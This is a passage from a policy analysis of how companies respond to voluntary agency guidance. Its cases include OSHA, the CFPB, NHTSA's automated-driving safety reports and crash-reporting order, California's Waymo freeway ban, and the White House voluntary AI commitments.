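In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to coerce companies. Parrillo thinks this is mostly wrong, because the pressure comes from statutes Congress wrote, regardless of what agency officials intend. If so, the pressure should outlast any particular guidance document. A company that follows guidance to keep its regulator happy has just as much reason to follow the replacement, even if it contradicts the original.

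A company can ask an agency for an exception to its guidance, but agencies often refuse. Each request takes staff time, and many agencies require a senior official to approve it. When one company gets an exception, its competitors complain and then ask for the same treatment. Companies therefore help make guidance rigid, even though their trade associations complain about the rigidity. Parrillo recommends that agencies publish a written reason for each exception and apply that reason to similar cases, but acknowledges that this is expensive.

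Companies follow lenient guidance without these pressures because they are glad to do what it allows. As Franklin also warned, the people the law is meant to protect seldom get to argue for stricter treatment.

### Where companies ignore guidance

Workplace safety is the clearest example of companies ignoring guidance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has so few inspectors that people Parrillo interviewed put the average wait for a visit at 70 to 140 years. Officials at Public Citizen told him that fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. John Newquist, who spent 29 years at the agency, said that the average construction company or manufacturer would follow its guidance "not at all", because complying with the binding rules was hard enough.

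Others disagreed or said nobody knew. A former deputy head of the agency said its guidance had a profound influence on the Fortune 100 companies he advised. But some large companies knew more about safety than the agency did, so they were more willing to question its advice. Automated driving developers are probably in the same position with NHTSA, which was still working out how to test their systems nine years after it published ADS 2.0.

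In consumer finance, companies under the same agency responded differently to its guidance. At the time of the study, the CFPB supervised about 150 large banks and more than 15,000 other firms, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. The banks, which faced regular examinations and needed federal approval for mergers and new branches, generally read its guidance and acted on it. A former senior CFPB official said the other firms often "hope the agency will never find them". The bureau issued two circulars on credit algorithms a few years later, so these probably had more effect on banks than on online lenders without a bank charter.

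David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, described two limits on the agency's guidance. It could not stop debt-settlement scams, and about 25 lawsuits against them were "slogs" because the agency had to prove each violation from scratch. The scams declined only after the FTC finished a binding rule. Guidance also could not raise standards among reputable companies, because the FTC could usually win cases only against firms that fell below standards the industry already accepted. Vladeck's one exception was a 2009 document on paid endorsements, which reminded advertisers on social media of a norm they already knew.

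NHTSA falls between these cases. It doesn't approve vehicles before sale or conduct anything like bank examinations. But it can order recalls, and it deals with a fairly small group of developers, many of them in regular contact with its staff. On this account, a developer would pay close attention to NHTSA's guidance when seeking an exemption, and otherwise follow the parts that suit it.

### The voluntary safety reports

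ADS 2.0 gave companies an easy way to show that they were following it. Any developer could publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, a report on how it addressed the 12 topics, and NHTSA would link to it from a public index. Fewer than half of the active companies NHTSA identified in 2024 had done so:

| Date | Companies with a report | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 holders of California testing permits | 26% |
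| 2020 | 23 | 66 holders of California testing permits | 35% |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies that NHTSA considered active | 46% |

The 2019 figures come from Krisher, a journalist who covered the NTSB's hearing on the Uber crash, and the 2020 figures come from FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. For 2024, NHTSA combined its index with California's permit list and the companies that had reported crashes, then removed those that had stopped operating in the United States. The rise is approximate because the comparison groups differ and some of the 16 companies in 2019 may not have held a California permit.

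By NHTSA's count, companies published at most six reports in any year from 2018 to 2024, and the agency now expects about four a year. In the 2025 renewal, it cut its estimate of the industry's annual work from 12,000 hours to 2,400. At 600 hours a report, the old estimate would have covered 20 reports a year.

The main reason so few companies took part is probably that a report brought them little in return. Some states may consider it when they issue permits, but NHTSA neither requires nor grades it. A company's lawyers may also have worried that its published claims would become evidence after a crash. Cost can't be the main reason, because NHTSA estimates the labour for one report at about $70,600, which may matter to a start-up but not to a large carmaker.

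In early statements to The Detroit News, which Consumer Watchdog reposted, Honda said it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future" and Hyundai said it was "not releasing anything at this point". Volkswagen said it would file a self-assessment when it began testing in the United States, and it later filed one.

An August 2026 copy of NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies and names nine more whose links no longer worked. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro are on the current list. So are Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024, and Ike, a truck developer that Nuro bought in 2020, so the index overstates how many active developers have a report. Tesla appears on neither list. Robomart is among the nine dead links, although NHTSA was considering its application for an exemption that summer. The 27 in the 2025 notice include four whose links were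 already inactive and two that pointed only to a web page.

### Updates and content

At least two companies had issued new versions of their safety reports by 2025, when NHTSA wrote that it was "not aware" of any company that had fully updated its report and that two had added an appendix. Uber updated its report after the NTSB criticized its safety practices (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020). Ford replaced its 2018 report in 2021 (Automotive Fleet, *Ford Updates Safety Self-Assessment for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2021).

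NHTSA's own dates suggest that other reports were updated too. Slides that the agency presented in June 2019, hosted by NIST, list 16 published reports, but its 2025 notice dates only two to 2018 or 2019. The notice most likely gives the date of the version then online, so newer versions had probably replaced some of the early reports. Companies may have kept their reports more current than NHTSA realised, which would suggest that the agency was not following them closely.

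The quality of the reports varied widely. Becic of the NTSB told FreightWaves that some were "quite detailed and technical" and others were "marketing brochures". NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that the reports have "very limited benefit", because they are voluntary, NHTSA does not evaluate them, and many lack meaningful technical information. The guidance was partly responsible, because NHTSA let each company choose its own format and, as Becic noted, gave developers no measures for judging whether they had met the goals for a topic.

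In March 2020, NHTSA answered the NTSB's two recommendations on the reports (NHTSA, 2020), but both were still open five years later. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported NHTSA's request to renew the programme but called renewal "insufficient" on its own.

Even a good safety report is weak evidence that NHTSA's guidance changed how a company designs its vehicles. A developer has to work on cybersecurity, testing and what the car does when a system fails, whether or not NHTSA lists them as topics. The guidance probably affected what companies published more than how they designed their vehicles. A better test would compare a company's engineering records from before and after September 2017, when NHTSA issued the guidance, but these records are private.

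### Compulsory crash reports

Until 2021 NHTSA had no regular way of learning about crashes involving automated driving. It learned of them from news reports, the police and other local bodies, or companies that chose to tell it. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required named manufacturers and operators to report such crashes.

NHTSA issued the order under 49 U.S.C. 30166, a provision on investigations that lets the agency demand reports "by general or special order". Unlike guidance, the order is binding, and companies named in it face civil penalties if they do not comply. NHTSA also did not have to go through notice and comment, as it usually would for a rule, so it could impose binding requirements almost as quickly as it could have published guidance. But the provision covers only information, so NHTSA could not use it to tell a company how its vehicles must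 drive.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The third amendment gave companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one in the original order, and no longer required reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. According to NHTSA, the amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies and monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. The order has thus continued under a new president in a lighter form, much as the vehicle guidance did in 2017.

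From June 2025, when the amended order took effect, to the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its discussions with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The voluntary reports have a different purpose, which is to describe a company's approach rather than a particular crash, and they have led to nothing comparable.

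The crash counts do not show which kind of system is safer. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that the 2021 order did not require companies to report how many miles their systems drove. A company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles, for example, would have four times as many crashes as one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but a lower rate of 4 per million miles, compared with 10.

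*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, that some companies can learn more about a crash than others, and that several reports may describe the same incident. The third amendment should have reduced the number of duplicate reports. A company whose cars send back detailed data will probably find and report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

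Researchers who want crash rates therefore depend on figures that companies choose to publish. NHTSA could have collected some of the missing data through the voluntary reports, as the insurers' research institute suggested, but it did not change them in 2025.

NHTSA is drafting a rule that would add the reporting requirements to its regulations, making them harder for a later administration to weaken. It had not published the proposal by the end of July 2026. Companies will probably object less to it than they would have in 2021, because they already collect the information and the agency has removed the parts it found least useful.

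### A voluntary programme that few companies wanted

NHTSA also tried to attract companies with benefits. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a programme for manufacturers, developers and fleet operators. Participants would have had to report to NHTSA, disclose information to the public and let an independent assessor examine their safety work. In return, they could have received exemptions from federal standards. Joining would have been voluntary, but a binding rule would have set the terms for participants.

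NHTSA published the proposal on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, and withdrew it on 26 June 2026. (Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) misdates the proposal to January 2026.) NHTSA said it withdrew the proposal because of its own reevaluation, the public comments and progress on its other automated driving work. Its main concern was that the programme was meant to oversee a large volume of driving, but the comments suggested participation would be "minimal".

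Industry groups objected to the paperwork in NHTSA's voluntary programme. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably "outweigh the benefit of program participation". The ACES Mobility Coalition said the programme "introduces unnecessary reporting burdens and new operational restrictions" without meaningful benefits. The National Safety Council instead wanted NHTSA to change the programme from "voluntary to mandatory", arguing that unproven technology should not operate on unpredictable public roads. Crowell & Moring reports that commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how far a federal programme should displace state oversight.

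Industry comments are an imperfect guide to what companies would have done. In Parrillo's interviews on workplace safety, people on both sides said trade associations and outside lawyers led the opposition to guidance. One employers' lawyer said that getting member companies to support a challenge was often "like pulling teeth". An association may therefore object to a programme that some of its members would have joined.

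NHTSA's prediction was still reasonable. A company with a conventional vehicle could already operate without AV STEP, so joining would have added reporting duties for little gain. Companies with unconventional vehicles had more reason to join. But NHTSA had since made its exemptions easier to get, so by 2026 a company could seek much of what the programme offered without joining it.

Zoox needed a commercial exemption to charge for rides, and a month after the withdrawal it accepted one whose operating terms NHTSA can revise. Developers will therefore accept continuing federal oversight when they cannot get what they want without it, as Parrillo's interviews on approvals would suggest.

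### A federal letter and a state ban

NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes is closer to the threats that Wu described. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, sent it to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, according to the Automotive Service Association's *NHTSA Urges Automated Driving System Developers to Improve Law Enforcement Interactions*. Fischer quotes the letter's finding of a "clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones.

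The letter told developers to bring solutions to meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and not an edge case. That wording may matter later, because NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect but not because a developer ignored a letter. No public account of the meetings shows what developers offered, so the letter may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

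Four months later, on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

The incidents involved road closures and police, like those the letter had warned about, but they do not prove that Waymo ignored it. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so even a much improved system will sometimes fail, and four months is a short time to redesign and test how a car interprets an unusual scene at freeway speed.

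NHTSA has authority over vehicles nationwide, but its letter asked Waymo for proposals, and the company could keep driving everywhere while it worked on the problem. California's decision required Waymo to stop freeway service in the state, and the company chose to stop it elsewhere too. A state that controls permission to operate can therefore influence a company's conduct beyond its borders.

### Promises made to the White House

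In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary pledges on matters such as testing AI models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Like agency guidance, the pledges covered conduct that the government encouraged but had no direct way to compel. They are not agency guidance, because the companies made the promises themselves and no agency was stating its view of the law.

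Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight pledges into specific criteria and scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. The average score on that pledge was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

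A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. A low score on testing is more informative, because publication is easier there and customers may value it. Counts of the vehicle safety reports have the same limitation as the study, because both show what a company published but not what it did.
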